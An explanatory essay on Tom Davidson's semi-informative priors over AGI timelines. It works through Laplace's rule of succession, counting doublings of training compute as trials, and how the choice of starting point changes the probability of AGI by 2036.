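# Counting doublings of AI compute as trials in a prior over when AGI arrives

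## The rule of succession and the prior that counts years

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive broadly take either an inside view or an outside view. An inside-view forecaster works out what building AGI would take, such as a certain amount of computation or the solution of certain problems, and when researchers will have it. An outside-view forecaster ignores the state of the technology and looks at how long comparable undertakings have taken. One outside-view method treats the history of AI research as a series of attempts at AGI and uses the number of failures so far to estimate the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

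Tom Davidson developed this method in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. The method gives a prior, which here means the probability someone should hold before considering any evidence about how good AI systems are. One attempt can be defined as a year of research or as a proportional rise in the computation used for the largest AI system. Counting years is the simplest version, and it includes nearly all the mathematics.

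### Laplace's rule

The mathematics comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen every day so far, and wants to estimate the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Dividing successes by trials gives a probability of 1, even after only two sunrises, which is absurd. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the successes and two to the trials before dividing. He took recorded history to be five thousand years long, or 1,826,213 days, and so put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to one. The blog post *The sun always rises?* (2009) reproduces the passage.

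AGI is the sunrise problem turned around, with a run of failures where Laplace had a run of successes. Let p be the chance that any one trial succeeds. It is the same for every trial, and nobody knows it. Laplace began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the true value is p, then n failures in a row have probability (1−p)ⁿ, so by Bayes' theorem the observer multiplies the weight on each value of p by that factor. High values lose nearly all their weight and low values keep most of it. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under the new weights:

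∫ p(1−p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1−p)ⁿ dp = [1/((n+1)(n+2))] ÷ [1/(n+1)] = 1/(n+2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance of success on the next trial is 1/2 before any trials, 1/3 after one failure, and 1/12 after ten failures. An observer would get the same results by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, then taking the plain frequency of success. Statisticians call these imaginary results virtual observations.

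Most accounts date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each calendar year since then is a trial, 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020, and Laplace's rule gives 1/66 as the chance of AGI in 2021. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. Davidson takes 2036 as his target year because Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had in 2016 put more than 10% on transformative AI within twenty years, and a common date makes the two figures comparable. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

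65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

since each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Laplace's rule gives implausibly high early forecasts, even though this number looks moderate. Applied in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, a 91% chance (1 − 1/11) within the first ten years, and a 98% chance (64/65) by the end of 2020. The Dartmouth organisers expected a significant advance from ten researchers in one summer, so a forecaster at the time had some reason for optimism. But the record of ambitious research comes nowhere near supporting a 50% chance of matching all of human cognition within a year. The early optimism also raises the later forecast, because past failures are the only reason the rule provides to doubt that AGI will come next year. It leaves out the fact that projects of this size usually take a long time,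 which anyone could have said in 1956, before a single failure.

A second defect is that the result depends on the length of a trial, even when nothing about AI has changed. If Davidson had counted in two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first ten years would have been 83%, and if he had counted in months, 99%. The choice of unit barely affects the forecast for 2036, because the starting assumption has little influence once many trials have failed. Counting in months gives 192/961, which is again 20%. Both defects arise because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whether it lasts a month or thirty years.

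In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his shorter account of the work, Davidson compares this to guessing how long a new building will last. If it has stood for a month, Laplace's reasoning implies that it should stand for about another month, which is silly because we know how long buildings last. Laplace himself granted that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be more confident that it will rise tomorrow than his formula allows, as Peter Gleeson recounts in an introduction to the rule for freeCodeCamp.

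### What an isolated observer should believe

Davidson fixes this by allowing some general knowledge while excluding any view on how AI is actually progressing. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one bulletin a year. Each bulletin reports the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computation, and whether AGI exists. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by a certain year.

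The observer knows that a serious scientific field is trying to build AGI, that most experts think it possible in principle, that such fields have achieved some very ambitious goals within decades, and that inventions that transform all of working life are rare. They know nothing about what any AI system can or can't do, and they have seen no survey of AI researchers and no estimate of the computation AGI would need. They can't even assume that present systems are too weak for AGI to arrive within two years. Their answer is therefore a starting point, which a forecaster who has that evidence should adjust up or down.

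To state the observer's belief, Davidson turns four features of Laplace's calculation into inputs that one can set:

- The first-trial probability is the chance given to the first trial before any failure. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how fast failures lower the estimated chance. Fewer means faster. Laplace's value is 1.
- The start of the count is the point after which failures count as evidence. In the calculation above it is 1956.
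- The definition of a trial fixes the step in some research input that makes one attempt, so far a calendar year.

The name "semi-informative prior" refers to what comes out when common sense and the record of comparable projects settle these inputs.

The update rule follows from the virtual observations. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N. If v of the virtual observations are successes, there must be vN of them in all for the share of successes to equal 1/N. After n real failures the share is v/(vN + n), and dividing top and bottom by v gives

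E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here E(p) is the expected value of p, which is the chance of success the observer should give the next trial. With N = 2 and v = 1, it equals Laplace's 1/(n+2). The formula replaces Laplace's flat distribution over p with a beta distribution, one of a family of curves between 0 and 1. Beta distributions are convenient here because updating one on a failure gives another. The denominator contains both grounds for doubt, with N representing the difficulty that was apparent beforehand and n/v representing what the failures have added.

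The right number of virtual successes, v, depends on how much failures should change the estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and v = 0.1, fifty years of failure lower the estimate to 1/600. Davidson thinks this drop is far too large, since fifty failures should surprise nobody when the chance of success was one in a hundred. With v = 10, the estimate falls only to 1/105 after fifty failures and 1/110 after a hundred, which he considers too small a change. With v = 1, it falls to 1/150 after fifty failures and 1/200 after a hundred. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

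Setting v = 1 has a practical attraction as well, because the first-trial probability then translates into a median. Let M = N − 1. After k failures the next trial fails with probability (M+k)/(M+k+1), and when one multiplies these fractions together for successive trials they cancel just as they did for Laplace. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next d trials comes to

d/(M + n + d)

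At the outset n is zero, so the probability of success within the first M trials is M/(M+M), or one half. A first-trial probability of 1/N therefore gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. If each trial is a year of effort, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 50% chance that AGI will take more than 299 years of effort.

### The calendar-year prior

Davidson's central choice for calendar years is in fact 1/300. Then M is 299, the failed years number 64, the years still to come number 16, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

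16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379 = 4.2%

This 4% is easy to confuse with the first-trial probability used to calculate it, which is a third of one per cent. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a useful visual guide, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, about twelve times the correct figure.

The same formula covers the rest of his range, always with v = 1 and the count starting in 1956. The middle column shows the probability that an observer in 1956, before seeing any failures, would have given to AGI arriving within the first sixteen years of research.

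| First-trial probability | AGI in the first 16 years, seen from 1956 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure greatly lower the estimate of a forecaster who starts with Laplace's rule, but barely change the estimate of one who starts at 1/1000. In this framework, the failures keep the estimate for 2036 from exceeding 16/80, or 20%, however small M is. But they can't lower anyone's estimate to 1%. A forecaster that low must have believed before the research started that AGI would probably take many centuries. The failures therefore give only limited support to the common argument that AGI cannot be near because people have been trying for so long.

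The result therefore depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes, groups of past cases that AGI resembles in some respect. He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years to succeed, but he discounts them because they are hand-picked successes. A cautious estimate of a 25% chance of success within the first hundred years gives a first-trial probability of 1/300. The lower end of his range, 1/1000, corresponds to a chance of about 5% in the first fifty years, and he is reluctant to go below that for a field with such aims.

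Davidson bases the upper end on other comparisons. He counts only two technological changes that transformed work and society, the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolutions. After allowing for the faster technical progress of modern times, he gets a ceiling of about 1/130 a year. Scientists are also trying to build many other transformative technologies, and if each had a chance above 1/100 a year, we would expect more breakthroughs per decade than we see. About 1 in 170 notable mathematical conjectures is resolved each year, according to data from the research project AI Impacts. This is the weakest of his analogies to AGI, although it has the best data.

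He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says that one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction. A factor of three around 1/300 runs from 1/900 to 1/100, which is nearly his whole preferred range, so the reference classes do little more than rule out extremes. The estimates may also count the failures twice. The first-trial probability should express what was reasonable in 1956, but the person choosing it in 2021 knows that the next 64 years brought no AGI, and this knowledge may be part of why AGI seems so ambitious. If it is, the estimates are too low.

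The remaining inputs matter much less. At 1/300, halving the virtual successes to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. Starting the count in 2000 instead, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises it to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, adds thousands of failures and lowers the chance to 0.22%, but it counts a year of the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, those seven millennia count as 139 trials and the chance is 3.1%.

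The same complaint applies, more mildly, to the years since 1956. The calendar-year prior counts 1957 and 2020 as one trial each, although far more researchers were working in 2020, with far more powerful computers. The only information it uses from the isolated observer's annual bulletin is whether AGI exists.

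## Why a trial is a proportional increase in the largest training run

Davidson also runs the calculation using compute instead of calendar years. Each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. Compute is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In practice, he uses the compute of the largest training run. During training, a developer adjusts a system's internal settings until it performs well on a large body of data.

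A trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far. If the record is 100 units, a run of 101 units adds one trial, a run of 200 adds about 70, and a run of 99 adds none. Each trial has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, as each year did when trials were calendar years, so a year in which the record rises tenfold matters far more than a year in which nobody breaks it. This assumes that larger training runs are a main cause of progress in AI, which Davidson treats as a hypothesis worth exploring, not as an established fact.

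### Steps of 1% and doublings

Nothing depends on the figure of 1%. Seventy successive increases of 1% roughly double the record, so a doubling can equally well be the trial, provided the chance per trial changes to match. The formula from the calendar-year prior shows how to change it. With one virtual success and n failures so far, the chance of AGI within the next d trials is

d/(M+n+d)

where M is the number of trials by which success was initially 50% likely. Going from doublings to 1% steps multiplies M, n and d by 69.7 each, and the factor cancels.

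In an invented example, the compute used in the largest training run has doubled thirty times since the count began and will double ten more times, and an observer at the start gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within thirty doublings. The chance of AGI in the next ten doublings is 10/(30 + 30 + 10), or 14%. If each trial is a 1% increase instead, both 30s (M and n) become 2,090 and the 10 (d) becomes 697, which gives 697/4,877, again 14%. The probability of success on the first trial falls from 1/31 for a doubling to 1/2,091 for a 1% step, but the chance of success within the first doubling is still 1/31. Davidson's own calculations use steps of 0.01%, about 6,930 to the doubling, so that the step size can't affect the results.

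Laplace's rule doesn't allow this adjustment, because it fixes M at 1 whatever the unit. So the chance of AGI within the first doubling is 50% if each trial is a doubling, but almost 99% if each trial is a 1% increase.

Other numbers of virtual successes need a slightly different formula. Let B be the number of virtual failures, the imaginary failures that represent how hard AGI looked at the outset, and measure it in doublings too. After x doublings without AGI, the chance of success in a further tiny fraction dx of a doubling is about v·dx/(B+x), which is the share of successes among all observations, imaginary and real. The chance of no AGI after n doublings is then

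exp(−∫ v/(B+x) dx) = (B/(B+n))ᵛ

with the integral running from 0 to n. The expression is accurate as long as the steps are small. Dividing its value for n + d doublings by its value for n gives the chance that the next d fail as well, ((B+n)/(B+n+d))ᵛ. With v = 1, B equals M and the chance of AGI is d/(M+n+d) again. If v is 0.5 and the chance for the very first step stays the same, B halves as well, from 30 to 15 in the example. The chance of AGI in the next ten doublings becomes 1 − (45/55)^0.5, or 9.5%, where v = 1 gave 14%.

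### From compute to technology

The choice of proportional steps needs an argument of its own. Davidson takes his from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the number of researchers determines how fast technology advances. For the compute prior he puts growth in the record where the researchers were:

Ȧ = δĊA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, C is the largest amount of compute that anyone has used on one system, and δ is a positive constant. A dot marks a rate of change, so Ċ is how fast C is rising. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further progress. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and if it is negative, new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

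To see what a rise in the record buys, divide both sides by A^φ and integrate over time. If φ is below 1, and technology starts from nothing when compute does, the result is

A^(1−φ)/(1−φ) = δC

so A is proportional to C^(1/(1−φ)). Each 1% increase in compute therefore raises technology by a fixed percentage, whatever level compute has reached. With φ = 0.5 the exponent on C is 2, and 1% more compute brings 2.01% more technology. With φ = −1 the exponent is 1/2 and the gain is 0.5%.

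Davidson then assumes that each 1% increase in the level of technology, A, has the same chance of leading to AGI. Since a 1% increase in compute always raises A by the same percentage, it also has a constant chance of leading to AGI, as a trial requires. The value of φ doesn't matter, because it affects only the size of that chance, which is unknown anyway.

The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from the history of twentieth-century research. In Jones's original model, technology A grows at a percentage rate of δLA^(φ−1), where L is the number of researchers. If φ were 1 or higher, this percentage rate would keep rising as the research workforce grew. But the number of researchers rose exponentially while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence about researchers, but the compute version rests on it only by analogy, and a bigger training run is a very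 different input from another year of somebody's work.

Technology would grow exponentially with compute only if φ were exactly 1. Equal absolute amounts of compute would then bring equal percentage gains, so each trial would be a fixed amount of FLOP rather than a doubling. Davidson knows of no evidence that φ has this exact value. If φ were above 1, the model would break down, because technology would become infinite at a finite amount of compute.

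The premise about technology has weaker support. Davidson has the impression that successive 1% gains in a technology involve similar amounts of qualitative progress, and that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent from one such gain to the next. They would become more frequent if equal absolute gains in A had the same chance of producing one, because 1% of a high level is more than 1% of a low one. The premise also reflects how little the isolated observer knows, since they can't estimate the level of technology AGI requires to within several orders of magnitude (each a factor of ten, or 3.32 doublings). But nobody has a scale for measuring A, so nobody can check whether 1% steps are equal in any useful sense. A forecaster with good reason to expect AGI near some particular level of compute should reject the premise, and even without such a reason, whether early and late doublings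 deserve the same chance is open to dispute.

### Counting every FLOP instead

The obvious alternative is to count each additional unit of compute as one trial. This is a much bigger change than replacing doublings with 1% steps, because it affects how many trials one period contains relative to another. Suppose the largest training run starts at one unit of compute and doubles every year.

| Years | Trials if each doubling counts | Trials if each unit counts |
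|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 11–20 | 10 | about 1 million |
| 21–30 | 10 | about 1.1 billion |
| 31–40 | 10 | about 1.1 trillion |

If each unit of compute counts as a trial, 99.9% of the trials in the first thirty years fall in the last ten. The failures of the first two decades therefore barely affect the forecast.

If units are trials, the coming decade holds about a thousand times as many attempts as the whole past. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the level that the record in fact reached after thirty years. The chance of AGI in the following ten years is then 14% with doublings as trials, as in the earlier example, but 1,023/1,025, or 99.8%, with units as trials. Further years without AGI wouldn't correct the forecast. Each new year contains as many attempts as all the years before it, so the chance for the next year settles close to 50%, even after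 a thousand years without AGI. Davidson considers the equivalent count for people, with one trial per researcher-year, and rejects it partly because of this behaviour.

Counting units also assumes knowledge that the isolated observer doesn't have. With v = 1, the middle 80% of the probability lies between one ninth of M and nine times M. If M is a number of units, that range covers less than two orders of magnitude, which is a very confident view of how much compute AGI needs. If M is thirty doublings, the range runs from 3.3 doublings to 270, or from ten times the starting level to about 10⁸¹ times. That is far too wide as a forecast of any actual training run. But compute can't grow exponentially forever, so the probability at the far end is in effect a chance that AGI takes an extremely long time or never comes. Davidson finds this convenient, since some readers may worry that the calendar-year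 prior gives too little weight to very late dates.

### Progress that sets no record

Ideally, Davidson would count 1% increases in the total compute ever used in AI research. He uses the largest single system instead because the total is harder to measure and forecast. In an earlier draft he tried counting 1% falls in the price of compute, but this left out the growth in spending.

The largest run is a good substitute for total research compute as long as its share of the total stays steady, even if that share is small, because the two then double equally often. If total research compute rises tenfold relative to the largest run, the count comes out 3.3 doublings too low. Counting only the largest runs certainly leaves out a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, and less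 than half for final training runs and inference (running finished models) combined.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. These are estimates from press reports, and the 2024 figure also depends on how hardware costs are spread over several years.

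OpenAI managed this by changing how it trained the model. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then train it further on chosen tasks (post-training). Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways to use extra post-training, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. By Epoch AI's rough figures, a developer could now spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that previously needed $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. With competitors catching up, OpenAI had neither the time nor the spare compute to work out the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

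GPT-5 doesn't count as a trial in the compute prior, because its training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's and so couldn't have been the largest to date when it was released in August 2025. If no larger run appears, Ċ, the rate at which the largest run's compute grows, is zero. Davidson's equation then implies that AI technology makes no progress, although it plainly did during this period.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model while adding almost no trials, even in a record-breaking run. Suppose the largest run so far used 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training. Tripling the post-training compute raises the total from 101 to 103, which counts as two trials of 1% each. Tripling the pre-training compute instead raises the total to 301, which counts as about 110 trials. Yet Epoch AI estimates that, at the time, tripling post-training was at least as useful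 as tripling pre-training.

The count also excludes inference, even when a model gives better answers by computing for longer before it replies. It's unclear, too, where one system's training ends. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute that went into the large one.

A training run can also set a compute record without bringing much progress. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, or about 1.6 doublings. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but didn't clearly outperform the best models from competing companies.

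The compute prior misses progress when methods improve but the largest training run doesn't grow. If methods always improved in step with larger runs, the chance per doubling would already include their contribution. One uncounted advance makes little difference to a count of dozens of doublings, so how much this weakens the prior depends on how long it lasts. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected it to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of a run's compute, and any further growth in it would then have to raise the total. Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

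Davidson suggests that future work could use a broader unit, a 1% increase in LᵅC^(1−α), where L is research labour and α sets its weight relative to compute. This would capture some of the progress behind GPT-5, because devising new methods takes research labour, but he leaves open how to choose a first-trial probability for this unit.

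## How much compute counts as the first trial

A count of years can start in 1956, but a count of doublings has to start at some amount of compute above zero. Halving an amount of compute never reaches zero, so there are infinitely many doublings between zero and any training run. If each doubling had the same nonzero chance of producing AGI, the first training run would have been certain to produce it. In the formula with one virtual success, the chance of no AGI after n doublings is M/(M+n), which approaches zero as n grows.

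Davidson avoids this by assuming that some small amount of compute could not have produced AGI and counting only the increases above it. He sets this amount at what $1 bought in 1956, so the first trial is an increase in spending from $1 to $1.01 at 1956 prices.

### What a dollar bought

Davidson's other figures imply an amount in FLOP. He takes the largest training run up to September 2020 to be that of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which used about 3×10²³ FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. That is 6.5×10¹⁶ FLOP for each dollar. He also estimates that the price of compute fell by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, so a dollar in 1956 bought

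(3×10²³ ÷ 4.6×10⁶) ÷ 10¹¹ ≈ 6.5×10⁵ FLOP

A first trial of 650,000 operations is about a week's work for someone doing one sum a second, day and night. GPT-3's training run was 4.6×10¹⁷ times as large, which is about 59 doublings.

The dollar is a round number and doesn't correspond to what anyone spent on an AI program in 1956. Davidson calls the choice arbitrary in a footnote, available in full in an older copy on Open Philanthropy's website, and argues that starting a couple of orders of magnitude higher or lower would barely change the results. In the same footnote, he also puts the fall in the price of compute at 13.5 orders of magnitude, compared with eleven in the main text. At 13.5, a dollar would have bought only about 2,000 FLOP, and the count to 2020 would rise from 59 doublings to 67. The figure that reproduces his published probabilities is eleven.

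### Why $1 or $100 makes little difference

Another of Davidson's footnotes says that starting at $10 would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 by about one percentage point, and starting at $100 by about two. The formula d/(M+n+d) shows when this is right. His central inputs imply an M of about 91 doublings, and his cautious forecast of spending allows about 11 more doublings between 2020 and 2036. With the $1 start, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

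11.1/(90.8 + 58.7 + 11.1) = 6.9%

Starting at $10 removes one order of magnitude from the count, or 3.3 of the 59 failures. The denominator falls from about 161 to 157, and the chance rises by about 0.15 of a percentage point. Starting at $100 brings the chance to 7.2%. Davidson's figure of one or two percentage points is therefore far too high for his central inputs. It fits the inputs behind the top of his range, where M is only about 6 doublings and spending grows fast enough for 21 more doublings by 2036. The denominator is much smaller with those inputs, so removing 3.3 failures raises the chance more, from 24.6% to 25.5%. Starting at $100 raises it to 26.6%.

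An earlier start makes little difference either. The earliest conceivable one is a single operation, which adds 19 doublings to the count.

| Start of the count | Failed doublings by 2020 | AGI by 2036, central inputs and cautious spending | AGI by 2036, inputs at the top of Davidson's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 78 | 6.2% | 20% |
| $1 in 1956 | 59 | 6.9% | 25% |
| $100 in 1956 | 52 | 7.2% | 27% |
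| 10²¹ FLOP | 8 | 10% | 60% |

These figures, which come from the formula with M held fixed, partly answer an objection posted under a copy of Epoch AI's guide to the method on the forum LessWrong. The commenter thought it made no sense to treat a "first trial" as clear-cut, let alone to give it a probability. Compute has no clear-cut first trial, but this hardly matters for any start within a few orders of magnitude of $1. It matters a great deal if the count could reasonably begin fifteen orders of magnitude higher, as in the last row.

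### Starting at the compute of a brain

Davidson judges a starting point by whether failures before it are much evidence about the chance of success after it. If everyone would have expected an attempt to fail, however easy or hard AGI later proves to be, its failure is no evidence that AGI is hard to build.

By this test the $1 start looks much too early. A million dollars in 1956 bought 6.5×10¹¹ FLOP. With the central inputs, an observer who starts at $1 gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving by that level, which is 20 doublings above the start (20/(91 + 20) = 18%). Joe Carlsmith, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power would match the human brain at cognitive tasks, with a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A brain working at that rate performs 6.5×10¹¹ FLOP in less than a thousandth of a second. It would be strange to give so little computation nearly a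 one in five chance of being enough, or to become more pessimistic about AGI because it wasn't.

The later start that Davidson considers comes from what he calls the brain debugging hypothesis. It says that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to fix faults and check that it works. Two weeks is about 10⁶ seconds, so at Carlsmith's median this takes

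10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁶ seconds = 10²¹ FLOP

Davidson calls this amount "brain debugging compute". Under the hypothesis, there was no chance of AGI until the largest training run used this much compute, so the count starts there. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much, so only 8 doublings count as failures, and the other 50 or so since 1956 are excluded. With M still at 91, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.9% to 10%.

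The starting point matters more in the compute prior than in the calendar-year prior because failures make up more of the denominator. In the calendar-year prior, at a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failed years are 17% of the denominator, so discarding most of them changes little. In the compute prior, the 59 failed doublings are 37% of the denominator.

Two weeks of running is a modest requirement, since it leaves out the compute needed to train the system. But the claim that AGI had no chance below 10²¹ FLOP is too strong. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a median, so he thought it about as likely as not that less would be enough, and a program might also match human abilities with less computation than the brain uses. A tenfold error would matter little, though, because starting at 10²⁰ or 10²² FLOP instead changes the 10% by about 0.3 percentage points.

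The sudden jump at the threshold is harder to accept. The chance of AGI per doubling is zero just below 10²¹ FLOP and highest just above it, then falls with each failure. Davidson concedes a similar point about calendar years. He suggests that someone who thinks AI research had no hope in its first ten years could start counting in 1966, but says the real chance would have risen gradually rather than all at once.

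### What else moves with the start

The 10% depends on keeping M at 91, which is questionable with a late start. M counts doublings from the start, so raising the starting compute raises the compute at which AGI was initially 50% likely by the same factor. That amount is about 10³³ FLOP with the $1 start and the central inputs, and about 10⁴⁸ FLOP with the late start. The brain debugging hypothesis gives no reason to think AGI is fifteen orders of magnitude harder.

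A forecaster who wants the halfway point to stay at 10³³ FLOP has to reduce M to about 40 doublings, and the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

11.1/(40.4 + 8.2 + 11.1) = 19%

Davidson pairs the late start with an M of 66 doublings, based on an estimate of the computation that evolution performed, and gets 13%. So the late start raises the central figure from 6.9% to between 10% and 19%, depending on the forecaster's estimate of M.

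A late start raises the probability much more when M is small, as the 60% in the table shows. Davidson doesn't defend any such figure, though he warns that combining a late start with a high first-trial probability can give very high results. He rejects outright a similar combination that gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three orders of magnitude of brain debugging compute, which would put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 30% and 50%. He thinks the evidence about brains is too speculative to justify so much confidence in such a narrow range of compute.

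### The year 2000

For priors that don't count compute, Davidson's late start is the year 2000. He chose it because, as he reads a price table from AI Impacts, $1 billion could first buy machines capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in roughly that year. Before then, nobody could have afforded hardware as powerful as a brain, so earlier failures to build AGI may be weak evidence of how hard it is to build once the hardware exists.

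In the calendar-year prior, this start leaves 20 failures instead of 64. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 8.9% to 12%. When each trial is instead a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI, Davidson's central estimate rises from 8% to 10%, and his high estimate from 15% to 25%.

Both late starts rest on Carlsmith's estimate, but they give very different dates because the 2000 start depends on how much compute someone could have bought, while the compute prior depends on how much someone actually used. A billion-dollar machine in 2000 could have performed 10²¹ FLOP in under two weeks. But even in 2020 the largest training run cost less than $5 million, and Davidson says training runs passed 10²¹ FLOP very recently. The summary table in his report confusingly labels the late start "2000" for every kind of trial, including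 compute, but he explains in his notes that the compute figures use brain debugging compute.

The case for 2000 is also weaker. Researchers before then could have found methods that needed less computing power than a brain, or solved many of the problems that don't depend on hardware. Their failure to do so is some evidence that AGI is hard. A prior that counts only compute excludes this work, on the assumption that progress toward AGI comes from larger training runs.

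Davidson also treats the two cases differently, but on simpler grounds. He puts 50% of the weight on a late start when compute is the trial, because he finds the brain debugging hypothesis plausible if compute is an important driver of progress. The 50% comes from giving equal weight to four versions of the compute prior, two of which start at brain debugging compute. He puts much less weight on a late start when the trials are calendar years or researchers' time, because the reasoning there is less speculative in general.

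### Whether the observer may know about brains

Starting the count late relies on information that the exercise was meant to exclude. The isolated observer may not use estimates of the computation AGI would need, or comparisons between the design of AI systems and the brain. Brain debugging compute is a lower limit, derived from the brain, on the computation AGI would need.

He admits that using such estimates "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report", but includes them because their conclusions were broadly similar to those of his other methods, which he takes as a sign that the results are robust. This overstates the agreement, since on the cautious spending forecast his late-start calculation gives 13%, almost twice the 7% he gets from the $1 start and his central inputs.

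Davidson defends other uses of excluded knowledge more generally by imagining that the isolated observer is given an extra fact and asking what they should then believe. He already does this when he assumes that AI research would become a serious scientific field, which nobody could have known in 1956, and when he supposes that compute drives progress.

The reply makes the late start consistent with the method, but the answer then depends on which facts the observer receives. An observer who learns the brain's computing power can see that training runs have only just become large enough to be worth counting, which raises the chance of AGI soon. The same observer still may not know that GPT-3 was far from matching human abilities, a fact that would lower the chance for the next few years. The $1 start also assumes that 650,000 operations were too few for AGI, but anyone at Dartmouth in 1956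 could have agreed to that.

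## Counting the doublings from 1956 to 2036

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. When both are measured in orders of magnitude, their growth simply adds up. On Davidson's figures, the compute a dollar buys rose by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest run went from $1 to GPT-3's $4.6 million, another 6.66 orders. The total is

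(11 + 6.66) × 3.322 = 58.7 doublings

Cheaper computing accounts for about 37 of these and bigger budgets for about 22.

### What researchers trained along the way

This count uses only its two ends, a dollar's worth of compute in 1956 and GPT-3 in 2020, but we can check it against estimates for the systems in between. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects compute estimates for 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952. Up to 2010, the trend in its data rises from about 3×10⁴ to 2×10¹⁴ FLOP, doubling every 21.3 months. The trend's value in 1956 is about 1.4×10⁵ FLOP, compared with the 6.5×10⁵ that a dollar bought on Davidson's figures. Starting from the trend's 1956 value gives 61 doublings to GPT-3 instead of 59. The close match is partly luck, since only 19 systems determine the trend before 2010 and the $1 start is arbitrary.

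Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as computing became cheaper, so budgets hardly grew. Davidson's 11 orders of magnitude over 64 years equal one doubling every 21 months, almost exactly the pace that Sevilla and colleagues found for training compute. The largest 2010 run in Epoch AI's table of notable models, which trained a language model at Johns Hopkins University, cost about $40 if the price of compute fell at a steady rate. Spending on the largest run then rose about 100,000-fold in ten years, as researchers took up deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and technology companies began to pay for it. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that training compute for most systems after 2010 doubled about every six months.

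The table below lists some of the models that broke the record, using Epoch AI's estimates. The last column counts doublings from $1 of compute in 1956.

| Release | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Doublings since 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | RNN LM | 5.4×10¹⁶ | 36.3 |
| January 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | 2.6×10¹⁸ | 41.9 |
| January 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | 1.9×10²¹ | 51.4 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1×10²³ | 58.7 |
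| April 2022 | PaLM | 2.5×10²⁴ | 61.7 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 64.8 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0×10²⁵ | 66.1 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 3.5×10²⁶ | 68.9 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 69.4 |

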